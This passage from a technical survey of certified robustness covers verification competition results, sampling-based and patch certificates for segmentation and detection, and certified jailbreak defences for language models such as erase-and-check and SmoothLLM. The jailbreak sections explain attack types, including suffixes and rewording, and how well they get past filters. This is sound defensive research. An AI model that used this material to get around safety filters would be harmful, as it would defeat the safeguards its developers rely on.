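Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report on 13 tools and 30 sets of problems, none of which involves segmentation. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines CROWN's linear bounds with a search that splits a problem into smaller cases when the bounds are inconclusive. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with an AI coding assistant, came second.

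The task closest to structured outputs uses a shrunken YOLOv2 detector on images of 52 by 52 pixels. The tools had to prove that at least one box would still identify the same object with enough confidence, and α,β-CROWN did so in 66 of 72 cases. This property is weaker than the guarantee from IBP IoU because it does not limit how far the box moves.

The difficulty of verification depends on more than the number of parameters. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of an image classifier with 138 million parameters, though some of them allowed changes to only one pixel. It settled only 38 of the 60 problems in another set, which was chosen to include difficult cases and used seven-layer networks and images of at most 64 by 64 pixels.

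Verification can handle attention layers, at least in tiny networks. The competition included two vision transformers, each with two or three layers and fewer than 80,000 parameters. α,β-CROWN proved 123 of the 200 robustness properties, and another tool, ACT, reported proofs of all 200. The organisers had removed most cases with known attacks, so this test would reveal few false proofs. A deterministic guarantee depends on the verification software being correct, and eight of the 13 tools in the main track returned at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample.

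### Guarantees for sampled perturbations

In *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space*, Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025) analyse much larger segmentation networks by using random sampling instead of worst-case analysis.

1. Draw random perturbations from a chosen distribution, run the network on each altered image, and record the average and the largest deviation of every score.
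2. Draw a fresh calibration sample. For each altered image, divide every score's distance from its average by the largest deviation from step 1, and keep the biggest ratio.
3. Sort these ratios and choose one near the top, for example the second largest of 8,000.
4. Multiply each score's largest deviation by the chosen ratio to get its range. Certify a pixel if the range for its label lies above those of all other labels.

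The statistical argument, known as conformal inference, makes no assumption about the network. If more than one in 1,000 random perturbations pushed some score outside its range, a calibration sample of 8,000 would contain at least eight such cases on average, and the chance of seeing at most one would be about 0.3%. So, with 99.7% confidence, at least 99.9% of new perturbations from the same distribution keep every score within its range. The method needs no correction for testing millions of pixels because step 2 keeps only the largest ratio across the whole mask.

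These ranges can be too wide because they treat each score separately. A second version describes the outputs as mixtures of outputs already observed and uses calibration only to bound the remaining error. This version took 18 minutes per image on street scenes of 720 by 960 pixels. An earlier method trained a small stand-in network and verified it with NNV, but NNV ran out of time or memory when many pixels could change.

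On full-size Cityscapes images, Hashemi and colleagues applied the simpler method to a network with 66 million parameters. The method took three and a half minutes per image and left less than 0.08% of pixels uncertified at every radius from 0.17 to 0.82. SegCertify abstained on 7% to 39% of pixels at the same radii.

The two sets of figures measure different things. Hashemi and colleagues' guarantee covers, with 99.7% confidence, at least 99% of perturbations sampled uniformly from the ball. It does not cover the worst perturbation, so it is not a certificate against an attacker, who needs only one that works. They leave worst-case distributions to future work.

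In an image this large, random perturbations are also very unlike attacks. A full-size street scene has about 6.3 million values, so a random perturbation of size 0.82 changes each by less than a tenth of a brightness step. It typically moves the image in the most damaging direction by only 1/2,500 of the perturbation's total size. Moving even 1% of that size in that direction would be an event of about 25 standard deviations, which sampling will never produce in practice. The method is therefore better suited to disturbances that nobody chooses, such as sensor noise, provided that the sampled distribution resembles the real one.

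NNV's developers also use this kind of sampling when networks in the verification competition are too large for their exact methods. Under the competition's rules, a probabilistic answer earns ten points, the same as a proof.

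## Certifying segmentation against adversarial patches

Most of the image certificates so far limit the total size of a change, which suits faint changes spread over the whole image. A sticker changes a small area completely. In the patch threat model, the attacker places one rectangle of limited size anywhere in the image and gives the pixels inside it any values, but cannot change any other pixels. Attackers can print such patches. *Certifiably Robust Perception Against Adversarial Patch Attacks* (Xiang, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2023) describes stickers that made a model read a stop sign as a speed limit sign.

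A patch changes an image by far more than the ℓ2 certificates cover. In a 512 by 512 pixel image, a patch covering 1% of the area contains about 7,900 colour values. Changing each by half its range gives an ℓ2 norm of 44, while the largest radius in the SegCertify tests was 0.82. A patch can also affect labels well outside the area it covers. In one demonstration, a 1% patch on a car's rear window changed the labels across much of the scene.

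### Why hiding the patch is not enough

Patch certificates for single labels usually involve making copies of the image with different parts hidden, so that some copies contain none of the patch. Derandomized smoothing, another method by Levine and Feizi, classifies each narrow column of the image separately and takes a vote. PatchCleanser, which Xiang, Sitawarin and colleagues rate as the strongest of these defences, covers different regions with one mask and then two, and certifies the label if the classifier labels every two-mask copy correctly. Both methods rely on a classifier being able to recognise an object from only part of it, such as a dog from its head.

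A segmentation network has to label the hidden pixels too. If a black rectangle covers them, an ordinary network treats the rectangle as an object in the scene, often a wall. Demasked Smoothing, which Yatsura, Sakmann and colleagues introduced in *Certified Defences Against Adversarial Patch Attacks on Semantic Segmentation*, first fills the hidden areas using an inpainting model, a network that reconstructs missing parts of a picture, and then segments the image. The method works with any segmentation network and needs no retraining.

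It offers two guarantees. Certified recovery ensures that a pixel keeps its label regardless of the patch's content or location. Certified detection is weaker because it allows the patch to change the label, but the change always triggers an alert at that pixel.

### Recovering labels by vote

For certified recovery, the most successful version of the method works as follows.

1. Divide the image into columns as wide as the largest patch the attacker may use.
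2. Make five copies. Show columns 1, 6, 11 and so on in the first copy, columns 2, 7, 12 and so on in the second, and continue in the same way. Hide everything else.
3. Fill the hidden columns of each copy with the inpainting model.
4. Segment all five copies and give each pixel its most common label.
5. Certify the pixels that have the same label in all five.

A square patch covering 0.5% of an image 512 pixels wide is 36 pixels wide. This gives 15 columns, and three of them are visible in each copy.

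A patch no wider than a column can overlap at most two neighbouring columns, and these appear in different copies. The attack leaves the other three copies unchanged, so their masks don't change either. If all five copies label a pixel "road" before the attack, at least three still do afterwards, and "road" keeps its majority. If only four agree, the attacker might change two of those votes, and "road" could lose two to three.

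The inpainting model may spread the patch's influence across an entire affected copy. The proof still holds because it already treats every vote from that copy as lost. The method adds no random noise, so the certificate has no error probability, but the inpainting model must always produce the same output from the same input.

Yatsura and colleagues also tried horizontal rows and two layouts made of patch-sized blocks. The blocks spread the visible areas more evenly, but a patch can then affect three or four copies, so the vote needs seven or nine copies. Columns certified the most pixels, 46% compared with 32% to 39% for the other layouts. Yatsura and colleagues suggest columns did best because most scenes have a horizon, so a vertical slice shows some of the sky, the buildings and the ground.

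### Detecting a changed label

For certified detection, the user keeps the network's mask for the original image and compares it with the network's masks for inpainted copies. Each copy hides one vertical strip, and the strips overlap enough that at least one completely covers any allowed patch. For a patch 51 pixels wide in a 512-pixel image, strips 75 pixels wide can start 25 pixels apart, which requires 19 copies. A pixel passes if the network gives it the same label in the original image and every copy. Otherwise the method raises an alert there.

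Suppose a pixel passes as "road" on the clean image, and an attacker then adds a patch. One strip hides the patch completely, so the copy masked by that strip is the same as before the attack and still gives "road". If the network labels the pixel "car" on the attacked image, the two labels disagree and the method raises an alert. The attacker therefore cannot change the pixel's label without raising an alert.

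The drawback is that alerts also occur without an attack, whenever inpainting changes a label. Xiang, Sitawarin and colleagues point out that an attacker can also force a model to raise alerts constantly. In a car, the system would then flag the segmentation mask as unreliable but have no other mask to use.

Only recovery can certify an image that may already contain a patch. Restoring the original pixels changes only one rectangle, so a certificate for the attacked image also covers the clean one. The detection guarantee applies only to pixels that would have passed on the clean image, which the user doesn't have. To estimate how much of an attacked image recovery could certify, Yatsura and colleagues certified clean images against two patches at once, which takes nine copies. With patches covering only 0.1% of the image, they certified 42% of pixels as correct.

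### Results on ADE20K

The main test ran BEiT-B, a transformer, on the 2,000 validation images of ADE20K, a set of indoor and outdoor photographs with 150 classes. Certified recall is the share of a class's true pixels that are certified as correct. Large classes, such as wall, sky and building, cover on average more than a fifth of the area of the images in which they appear.

| Measure | Detection, 1% patch | Recovery, 0.5% patch |
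|---|---|---|
| Pixels certified and correct | 63.6% | 46.2% |
| mIoU without an attack | 0.53 | 0.25 |
| Correct pixels with a false alert, as a share of all pixels | 20.0% | none |
| Certified recall, mean over large classes | 57.3% | 41.3% |
| Certified recall, mean over all classes | 32.6% | 13.0% |

Detection certifies more pixels than recovery, even against a patch twice as large, because each detection copy loses only one strip of the image, while each recovery copy loses four fifths. Detection also leaves the network's mask unchanged, so its mIoU stays at 0.53. But that score ignores false alerts, and Xiang, Sitawarin and colleagues criticised an early version of the results for this omission. The network labels about 84% of pixels correctly, but nearly a quarter of those raise an alert without an attack. If alerts count as errors, accuracy without an attack is 64%, the same as the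 certified figure.

Recovery raises no alerts but halves the mIoU, even without an attack. It certifies an average of only 13% of the pixels in each class, so most of its certified pixels belong to large surfaces. On COCO-Stuff-10K, with an older convolutional network, the method certified 47% of pixels for detection and 30% for recovery.

Yatsura and colleagues compared Demasked Smoothing's recovery method with two adaptations of derandomized smoothing on 200 ADE20K images, using another transformer, Swin. Demasked Smoothing certified 47% of pixels as correct, with an mIoU of 0.19. The first adaptation, which showed one column at a time and inpainted the rest, certified 45%, but its mIoU was only 0.09. The second, which left out the inpainting, had an mIoU of 0.004. It still certified 28% of pixels because it labelled almost everything as wall, and walls are common in these photographs.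 Neither adaptation used a network trained to segment a scene from a single column, so derandomized smoothing might do better with one.

Certifying all 2,000 images on five graphics processors took 1.2 hours for recovery and two hours for detection, or about 11 and 18 processor-seconds per image. The copies don't depend on one another, so enough processors could handle them all at once.

### Inpainting quality and small objects

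Inpainting accounts for most of the method's performance. In the tests with Swin, filling the hidden areas with black instead reduced the certified share from 63% to 21% for detection and from 47% to 19% for recovery. With an older inpainting model, the certified share for recovery was 32%, compared with 47% for ZITS, the model used in the main tests. ZITS and LaMa, another recent model, differed by less than one point. As with denoisers, a poor reconstruction never invalidates the certificate.

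No inpainting model can be expected to restore an object that is completely hidden. In recovery, a pedestrian 30 pixels wide in the 512-pixel image appears in at most two of the five copies. The model will probably draw road in the pedestrian's place in the other three, so "road" wins the vote even without an attack. In detection, at least one strip hides the pedestrian completely, for the same reason that one hides any patch. The model probably draws road there too, so the pedestrian triggers an alert even without an attack.

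Part of this problem is unavoidable, because a patch can cover a small object entirely, and then even a person couldn't find it. The rest comes from using full-height strips. A 51-pixel square patch can't cover a lamp post 20 pixels wide and 300 tall, but a strip can hide all of it. Hiding 75-pixel squares instead would leave most of the post visible, but it would take 19 × 19 = 361 masked copies of the image.

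Single-label certificates have a similar weakness when a small detail decides the label. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) describes how a mask can hide the digits of a speed limit. The original PatchCleanser certified at most 4.8% of signs, and training the classifier on masked images raised this to 53.5–60.0%. Similar training might help segmentation networks cope with inpainted copies, but it could not recover an object that a mask hides completely.

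### Patch certificates for object detectors

For object detectors, the main concern is a hiding attack, in which a patch makes the detector miss an object. *DetectorGuard* (2021) gives a detection guarantee. It compares an ordinary detector's boxes with the output of a more robust model that marks where objects are, and raises an alert if the more robust model finds an object with no box around it.

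*ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) recovers the missing box instead. It draws 30 vertical and 30 horizontal lines across the image and runs the detector twice for each line, hiding one side and then the other, which gives 120 masked copies. If a line doesn't cross the patch, one of its two copies hides the patch completely. Unlike Demasked Smoothing, the defence therefore doesn't require the patch's size or shape in advance.

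The masked copies produce many duplicate boxes. ObjectSeeker discards a box from a masked copy if a box from the full image covers more than 60% of it, and merges the remaining duplicates. An attacker might use a false box in the full image to get a correct one discarded, but the false box must then overlap the object too. Suppose an object covers 10,000 pixels, and a copy without the patch gives a box of 7,000 pixels, 500 of them outside the object. To remove this box, a full-image box must cover more than 4,200 of its pixels. At most 500 of those are outside the object, so the full-image box covers more than 3,700 pixels of the object, or 37%. Merging can only enlarge a box, so the final output always includes one that covers more than 37% of the object.

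The next table gives the share of objects certified against a 1% patch, using a detector built on Swin. At the chosen confidence thresholds, the detector finds 80% of objects in VOC and 60% in MS-COCO without an attack. An object counts as certified if some box is guaranteed to cover at least part of it, whatever the label.

| Patch position | VOC, DetectorGuard | VOC, ObjectSeeker | MS-COCO, DetectorGuard | MS-COCO, ObjectSeeker |
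|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far from the object | 31% | 71% | 11% | 38% |
| Close to the object | 23% | 58% | 7% | 27% |
| Over the object | 10% | 27% | 2% | 14% |

The last row also applies to an attacker who can put the patch anywhere, since a patch on the object is the hardest case. ObjectSeeker lowers average precision on unattacked images by only about one point, but its guarantee is much weaker than the IoU bounds for boxes. A single box around the whole image would satisfy it without showing where a pedestrian is.

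When a model labels everything in a photograph, a single patch may be unable to remove several labels at once. *PatchDEMUX* (Jacob, Xiang and Mittal, 2025) gives an example in which the dog and bicycle labels are vulnerable to a patch at the bottom left, and the people label only to one near the top. One patch cannot be in both places, so at least one of the three labels survives, even though none is safe individually. On MS-COCO, with a 2% patch, this argument raised certified average precision from 41.8% to 44.9%.

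Demasked Smoothing could use the same idea to count the pixels whose labels a patch cannot change. If a pixel's vote is four to one, a patch that touches the dissenting copy can change only one of the four winning votes, so the label still wins three to two. Counting these pixels separately for each patch position and taking the lowest total would give a collective certificate at least as good as the current count.

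### Certificates since 2022

Demasked Smoothing still appears to have the best certified results for segmentation against patches. In 2025, Jacob et al. and Massena et al. each cited only one certified patch defence for this task. *Towards Robust Semantic Segmentation against Patch-based Attack via Attention Refinement* (2024) makes segmentation transformers harder to attack, and *PBCAT* (2025) does the same for object detectors through adversarial training, but neither provides a certificate.

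Patch certificates for single labels have continued to improve. *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) needs only one round of masks and certifies up to 13.4 percentage points more images than PatchCleanser. Two other methods address weaknesses that Demasked Smoothing shares. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) extends certified detection to images whose masked copies give different labels, the case in which Demasked Smoothing cannot certify a pixel. *MRCert* (2026) certifies some images that already contain an adversarial patch. Applying either method to segmentation would still require a way to label the pixels behind each mask.

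## Certifying a judgement about generated text

Most certificates for language models cover a single label, such as harmful or harmless, that a second program assigns to the reply, rather than the reply's exact words. Two refusals in different words then count as the same answer, so the single-label proofs can be used again. Most of this work aims to stop jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model produce text its developers trained it to refuse.

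The certified label can apply to the prompt or to the response. A prompt filter labels a request before the model answers it, and its certificate guarantees that a harmful request keeps its label when an attacker alters it. A response judge labels what the model wrote, so its certificate covers the model and the judge together. The filter's certificate doesn't cover how the model answers a request that the filter lets through, and a certified "harmless" label on a response allows any harmless reply, including a wrong one.

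Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, describe certifying either a filter or a judgement of the model's response, but they certify only filters because useful bounds for judged responses are harder to obtain. They also describe the narrower goal of proving that a reply does not begin with "Sure", the opening that most attacks try to force. That proof would not help against an attacker who aims for a different opening.

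Some guarantees in this area are worst-case proofs, which cover every attack within a stated limit. Others are conditional estimates, which give a success rate that holds only if attacks behave in an assumed way.

### Checking a prompt with parts erased

*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) gives the simplest worst-case proof. Its method, erase-and-check, needs a prompt filter and a limit d on how many tokens an attacker may add. For tokens added at the end of a prompt, it works as follows.

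1. Apply the filter to the whole prompt.
2. Erase the last token and apply the filter again, and continue until d tokens are gone.
3. Reject the prompt if the filter labels any of these versions harmful.

Suppose the filter labels a request P harmful, and an attacker adds a suffix of m tokens, where m is at most d. Erasing the last m tokens gives P back, so the filter also checks P itself and the method rejects the prompt. The proof assumes nothing about the suffix beyond its length and uses no random noise.

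The certified rate therefore equals the filter's detection rate on unaltered harmful requests. On AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests, that rate was 92% with Llama 2 as the filter and 100% with DistilBERT, a much smaller model that Kumar and colleagues trained for the task. Llama 2's answers vary from run to run, so its figure is an average over 60,000 trials.

Neither rate depends on d, but a larger d can make the method reject more safe prompts, because each extra check is another chance for the filter to make a mistake. With d = 20, the method makes 21 checks. If each check wrongly rejected 1% of safe prompts independently, the method would reject 19% of them. It accepted 97% of safe prompts with Llama 2 and 98% with DistilBERT, so the filters' errors must be rarer than that or mostly fall on the same prompts. Kumar and colleagues also trained DistilBERT on shortened versions of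 safe prompts.

The number of checks grows quickly if the attacker can add tokens elsewhere. The table gives the number of versions to check for an attacked prompt of 100 tokens.

| What the attacker adds | Versions to check |
|---|---|
| Up to 20 tokens at the end | 21 |
| One block of up to 20 tokens anywhere | 1,811 |
| Two blocks of up to 20 tokens each | about 1.3 million |
| Up to 20 tokens scattered anywhere | about 7 × 10²⁰ |

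Checking a random 30% of the versions still caught more than 90% of the prompts from one known attack. This shortcut has no certificate, since P may not be among the versions checked.

The proof covers only additions. If an attacker replaces or deletes a word of the request, no erasure can recover P. Even a suffix can merge with the end of the last word to form a different token, and the filter then receives only shortened versions of P.

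### Random copies and a very low threshold

Chen and colleagues certify filters against replaced tokens. They apply the filter to many randomly altered copies of a prompt and use the share that it labels harmful. In the simplest version, the program hides each token with probability β. If an attacker replaces d tokens, the program hides all of them in a fraction β^d of the copies, and those copies are the same as they would be without the attack. If the share was p before the attack, it is afterwards at least

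p − (1 − β^d).

Suppose β = 0.25 and p = 0.999. After one replaced token the guaranteed share is 25%, and after four it is 0.3%. A majority vote would therefore have no certificate against even one replaced token. A filter can use a lower threshold, however. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026) follows Chen and colleagues in rejecting a prompt if the share exceeds 0.0046%, or about one copy in 22,000. With that threshold, the prompt in the example is still guaranteed to be rejected after four replaced tokens. The rule is close to that of erase-and-check, which rejects a prompt if the filter labels even one version harmful.

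A threshold this low makes false alarms more likely, because one copy in 22,000 labelled harmful is enough to reject a safe prompt. The filter must also detect very small shares of copies labelled harmful. If the true share is just above the threshold, there is a 99% chance that 100,000 copies include at least one labelled harmful, but a 63% chance that 10,000 copies include none. The certificate covers the exact share, so a filter that runs too few copies can miss an attack that the certificate rules out.

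Replacing tokens with random ones gives bounds at least as good as those from hiding them. With random replacement, Chen and colleagues certified a GPT-4o filter on AdvBench against an average of 2.02 replaced tokens anywhere in the prompt. When the attacker could change only a suffix, they certified a Llama-3-8B filter against an average of 6.41. These are worst-case guarantees, apart from a small probability of sampling error, and they hold regardless of how the filter works.

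The numbers are small partly because of the task. Delattre and colleagues observe that changing one or two tokens in an unsafe prompt often switches a filter's decision. If the new wording is actually harmless, the label should change.

### Changing the text and the image together

A picture and a caption can each be harmless but form a threat or an insult together, so a filter has to label the pair. In May 2026, Delattre and colleagues published a worst-case certificate for such filters. The main attacker they consider can add up to d tokens to the end of the text and change the image by up to ε in ℓ2 norm.

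Two separate certificates, one for the text and one for the image, do not add up to a joint one, because both changes reduce the same share of votes. The case of hidden tokens shows how they interact. After the text attack, a fraction β^d of the copies still have the same text as before. In the worst case, the share labelled harmful among them is

s = (p − (1 − β^d)) / β^d.

If the program also adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the image, the total share after both attacks is at least

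β^d × Φ(Φ⁻¹(s) − ε/σ).

With β = 0.25, p = 0.999 and two changed tokens, the guaranteed share is 6.15%. Also changing the image by σ lowers it to 5.46%. For suffixes, Delattre and colleagues use random replacement, which needs a longer calculation but gives stronger certificates.

The experiments used LLaVA-Guard, a safety filter for text and images, on 400 memes whose text and image it labelled unsafe only in combination. The averages below cover the 100 memes for which at least one method gave a certificate, so they overstate the result for a typical meme.

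| Noise on | Average image radius | Average number of added tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Image only | 3.99 | 0 |
| Text only | 0 | 3.26 |
| Both | 3.76, with one added token | 3.07 |

The joint method certified almost nothing against attacks that added five or more tokens. When the attacker could change tokens anywhere in the text, the average certified radius fell to 0.33 tokens. The low threshold also makes the image radii much larger. With noise only on the image at σ = 1, requiring a majority vote instead would shorten every radius by 3.91.

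The suffix certificate also requires the program to know where the original prompt ends, because it adds text noise only to the appended tokens. The program can know this when software attaches an outside document to a fixed instruction, but not when one person types the whole prompt. Adding noise to the whole text removes this requirement, but at β = 0.25 it lowers the filter's accuracy on these memes to about a third. Certifying one meme took about 500 seconds on a modern graphics processor. A faster version took 44 seconds but gave smaller certificates.

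### Judging the response to a noisy image

Seferis and colleagues certify a judged response instead of a filter. Their model takes an image and a written question and returns text. The attacker can change the image within an ℓ2 limit, but not the question. The program adds Gaussian noise to copies of the image, generates a response to each, and uses a judge, usually another language model, to label each response harmful or harmless. Cohen and colleagues' theorem allows any function as the base model, so it applies to the model and the judge combined. If a share p of the responses is labelled harmless, the radius is again σ × Φ⁻¹(p).

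This certificate holds however poor the judge is, but it guarantees only the judge's label. To reach the true label, Seferis and colleagues assume that the judge makes mistakes at the same rate e in both directions, with e below one half. If the true share of harmless responses is p, the judged share is then

q = e + p × (1 − 2e).

Whenever q is above one half, p is at least as large as q. For example, p is 0.94 when e = 0.05 and q = 0.90. Ignoring the judge's errors therefore gives a smaller radius than the true one, so the certificate remains valid.

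Equal error rates are a strong assumption. Suppose only 45% of the responses are truly harmless, and the judge labels 20% of the harmful ones harmless but never labels a harmless one harmful. It then labels 45% + 0.2 × 55% = 56% of all responses harmless. With enough copies, the method certifies "harmless" even though 55% of the responses are harmful.

The same approach works when the labels are a robot's possible actions, or groups of answers with the same meaning. The program forms these groups by comparing each new answer with those already stored, so the groups can depend on the order in which answers arrive. The proof avoids this problem by assuming that only two kinds of answer exist.

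With the usual 100,000 noisy copies, the model would have to write 100,000 responses for each image. Seferis and colleagues keep the standard test and calculate how much radius a smaller sample costs. If the winning label gets an observed share v of n votes, the lower confidence bound is approximately

v − z × √(v(1 − v)/n),

where z is 3.29 for α = 0.001. For an observed share of 90%, this gives:

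| Noisy copies | 100 | 1,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower bound on the share | 80% | 87% | 90% |
| Certified radius | 0.85σ | 1.12σ | 1.26σ |

Using 1,000 copies instead of 100,000 shortens the radius by only 11%. Seferis and colleagues conclude that a hundredth or a thousandth of the usual number is enough, with minimal loss. The loss is larger when the votes are nearly unanimous, as they should be for a model that reliably refuses. With 100 unanimous copies, the radius is 1.5σ, less than half the radius with 100,000. A smaller sample never makes the certificate invalid, because the confidence bound accounts for sample size.

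### Guarantees that assume attacks are fragile

SmoothLLM (Robey et al., 2023) also takes a vote over judged responses, but it alters the text of the prompt. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (Kumarappan and Mehrotra, 2025) describes its steps.

1. Make N copies of the prompt and randomly change a fixed share of the characters in each.
2. Generate a response to each copy and have a judge decide whether it is a jailbreak.
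3. Take the majority decision and return one of the responses that agree with it.

The guarantee rests on the assumption that the attacker's suffix is k-unstable, meaning that it stops working once k or more of its characters change. Let a be the probability that one altered copy does not lead to a jailbreak. The proof, given in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), adds up the cases in which at least half of the copies are safe:

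P(defence succeeds) = Σ C(N, t) × aᵗ × (1 − a)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, for t from N/2 (rounded up) to N,

where C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N.

Suppose a prompt has 240 characters, 100 of them in the suffix, and the program changes 24 of the 240. In about 86% of the copies, at least eight of the changes fall in the suffix. If the suffix is 8-unstable, a is 0.86, and a vote over ten copies succeeds 99.9% of the time.

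Voting over more altered copies helps only if the attack fails in most of them. If an attack still works in 60% of the copies, a vote over ten copies stops it 37% of the time, and a vote over 100 stops it only 3% of the time. The proof does not rule out an attacker finding a suffix that survives such changes. SmoothLLM's guarantee is therefore a conditional estimate that covers only suffixes with the assumed weakness.

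Kumarappan and Mehrotra tested the assumption with 500 harmful requests on Llama 2 and Vicuna, both with seven billion parameters. Attacks became less successful as more characters changed, but the success rate never dropped to zero. In one test on Llama 2, it followed the curve

0.292 × e^(−0.376k) + 0.013

after k changes. They therefore assume only that an attack works with probability at most ε once k characters have changed. (Here ε is a probability, not an attack size.) On this curve, six changes bring the rate below 5%. In the 240-character example, ε = 0.05 with k = 8 lowers a to 0.82, and the vote still succeeds 99.6% of the time.

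This assumption is more realistic but hard to measure, because the curve gives an average over many suffixes, while the formula requires a limit for the particular suffix in use. If one suffix in 20 works in every altered copy and the others never do, the average is 5%, yet no amount of voting stops that one suffix. Kumarappan and Mehrotra caution that the curve may not hold for other models or attacks.

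A version from May 2026 adds a repair step. In Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026), *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, the program randomly alters characters or words in each copy, then rewrites the copy, for example by correcting the spelling or paraphrasing it, before the model answers. The paper proves that the majority refuses with probability at least 1 − ε if each copy leads to a refusal with probability at least

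½ + √(ln(1/ε) / (2N)).

This estimate is also conditional and certifies no number of tokens, because nobody knows the refusal probability for an attack that has not yet appeared. The bound is loose, although the paper calls it tight. For ten copies and a 95% success rate, it requires each copy to refuse with probability 89%, while the binomial formula requires only 70%. With two copies, a faster setting in the same paper, a 95% success rate would require a refusal probability above 100%, so the theorem cannot guarantee that rate.

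Lin, Niu and colleagues try to use a Lipschitz constant to derive the refusal probability from the amount of disruption. But a Lipschitz constant only sets a maximum on how fast the refusal rate can rise, and their argument is valid only if the rate rises at least that fast.

### A token-removal proof with an error

*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, February 2026) proposes a worst-case certificate for whether a model refuses. The attacker can replace r of the N tokens in the user's part of the prompt but cannot alter the fixed instructions around it. The method keeps the fixed text and k randomly chosen user tokens, hides the rest, and records whether the model refuses. It repeats this 100,000 times and takes the majority result. Cheng and colleagues tested it on Llama-3-8B, which they had trained further to cope with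 hidden tokens. They say the attacker can also insert and delete tokens, but the proof compares prompts position by position, so one insertion near the start shifts every later token and can count as many replacements.

A copy contains none of the replaced tokens with probability

ρ = C(N − r, k) / C(N, k).

In the worst case, all the other copies switch from refusing to complying. This lowers the share of refusals by 1 − ρ and raises the share of compliant answers by the same amount, so refusal is safe only if it leads by more than 2(1 − ρ). Cheng and colleagues reach this condition in their proof, but their theorem and program use 1 − 2ρ, which is smaller by 1.

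A simple case shows that the printed theorem is false. Suppose the program keeps 70% of the user's tokens in each copy, and the model refuses every copy. An attacker then replaces one token with a word that makes the model comply whenever it appears. The word is in 70% of the copies, so the model complies with most of them. Yet the theorem implies that the refusal is safe, because its lead of 1 is more than 1 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.4.

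The next table compares the median radius that Cheng and colleagues report with the largest radius the correct condition allows, even with a unanimous vote. The last column gives the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Tokens kept | Reported median radius | Largest possible radius | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28 | 6 | 34% |
| 20% | 24 | 3 | 49% |
| 30% | 21 | 1 | 56% |
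| 50% | 15 | 0 | 66% |
| 70% | 8 | 0 | 68% |

Cheng and colleagues recommend keeping 70%, a setting at which the proof certifies nothing. In their attack tests, which do not depend on the theorem, the success rate of a well-known suffix attack fell from 84% to 1.2% at that setting.

*CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses a related method to certify the label when a language model classifies a text or solves a maths problem. The program hides random words and fills the gaps with synonyms. With ChatGPT-3.5, the paper reports average radii of 3.5 replaced words for news topics, 1.6 for film reviews and 1.2 for maths problems. The proof requires the filled-in words not to depend on the hidden ones, but a synonym depends on the word it replaces, so the program may fill the same gap differently after an attack.

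Two other choices weaken the result, so the radii are conditional estimates. The program first shortens the text to its most important words and counts changes only in the shortened version, even though an attack on the full text could change which words remain. The bound also includes a factor between 0 and 1 for how well the synonyms preserve the prediction, and a value below 1 is a further assumption.

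### Wrong judges, reworded requests and unchecked replies

The certified rate already accounts for the filter's mistakes. With Llama 2 as the filter, the rate is 92%, so erase-and-check gives no guarantee for the other 8% of the AdvBench requests. But the rate applies only to requests like those in the test. DistilBERT reached 100% after being trained on examples from AdvBench, and it could miss other kinds of harmful requests.

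An attacker can also target the filter or judge directly. The worst-case proofs cover such attacks because they hold for any filter and any attack within the limit. The guarantees for SmoothLLM and disrupt-and-rectify smoothing do not, because they take as given a probability that changes when an attack misleads the judge.

Reworded requests are a more serious problem. An attacker can change every token by turning a request into a story or a hypothetical question. Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) point out in *Breaking the Assumptions* that the conditions behind erase-and-check and SmoothLLM do not cover such fluent requests. Lin, Niu and colleagues compared the defences on Vicuna. The first three columns of results give the share of attacks that succeeded, and the last gives the model's accuracy on a test of ordinary instructions. PAIR and AutoDAN-Turbo are automated attacks that reword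 the request.

| Defence | Added suffix | PAIR | AutoDAN-Turbo | Instructions followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 98% | 80% | 38% |
| Erase-and-check | 0% | 6% | 37% | 19% |
| SmoothLLM | 9% | 52% | 52% | 20% |
| Disrupt-and-rectify | 0% | 20% | 38% | 37% |

Erase-and-check stopped every suffix attack but let through more than a third of the AutoDAN-Turbo attacks. It also halved the model's score on ordinary instructions, a much larger loss than expected from the 97% and 98% acceptance rates Kumar and colleagues reported. Adapting PAIR to disrupt-and-rectify smoothing raised its success rate only from 20% to 22%. This small increase is weak evidence of robustness, since Chen and colleagues warn that randomness can hinder an attacker's search even when successful attacks exist.

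A token-based certificate can still help with reworded requests. If the filter classifies the new wording as harmful, erase-and-check also protects that detection against added suffixes. The number of rewordings a filter detects has to be estimated by testing, because no token limit describes the set of texts with the same meaning.

Finally, the reply can change even when its label stays the same. An attack could make the museum's assistant give the wrong opening time, and the certificate would still hold. Where the wording or the facts matter, users need guarantees on the tokens themselves or on the probability of particular texts.

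The user may receive text that the judge has not labelled. SmoothLLM returns a judged response, but the model wrote it for an altered prompt, which may explain part of SmoothLLM's low score on ordinary instructions. Disrupt-and-rectify smoothing answers the original prompt whenever the vote is to accept. This keeps its score close to the undefended model's, but no judge checks the final answer.

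## Bounding the probability of unwanted text for every prompt

Certificates for prompt filters cover attackers who add or replace a few tokens, but not those who rewrite the whole request. Emde and colleagues guarantee a limit on the probability of each unwanted text that holds for every prompt. They call this domain certification and designed it for assistants that handle one subject, such as medicine.

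### Two definitions

Let M(y | x) be the probability that the system returns the text y after the prompt x. The system has an atomic certificate for y, with bound ε_y, if

M(y | x) ≤ ε_y for every prompt x.

A domain certificate with bound ε requires an atomic certificate with ε_y ≤ ε for every text y in a set U of unwanted texts. These bounds must hold for every prompt, including jailbreaks, invented stories and strings of random symbols of any length.

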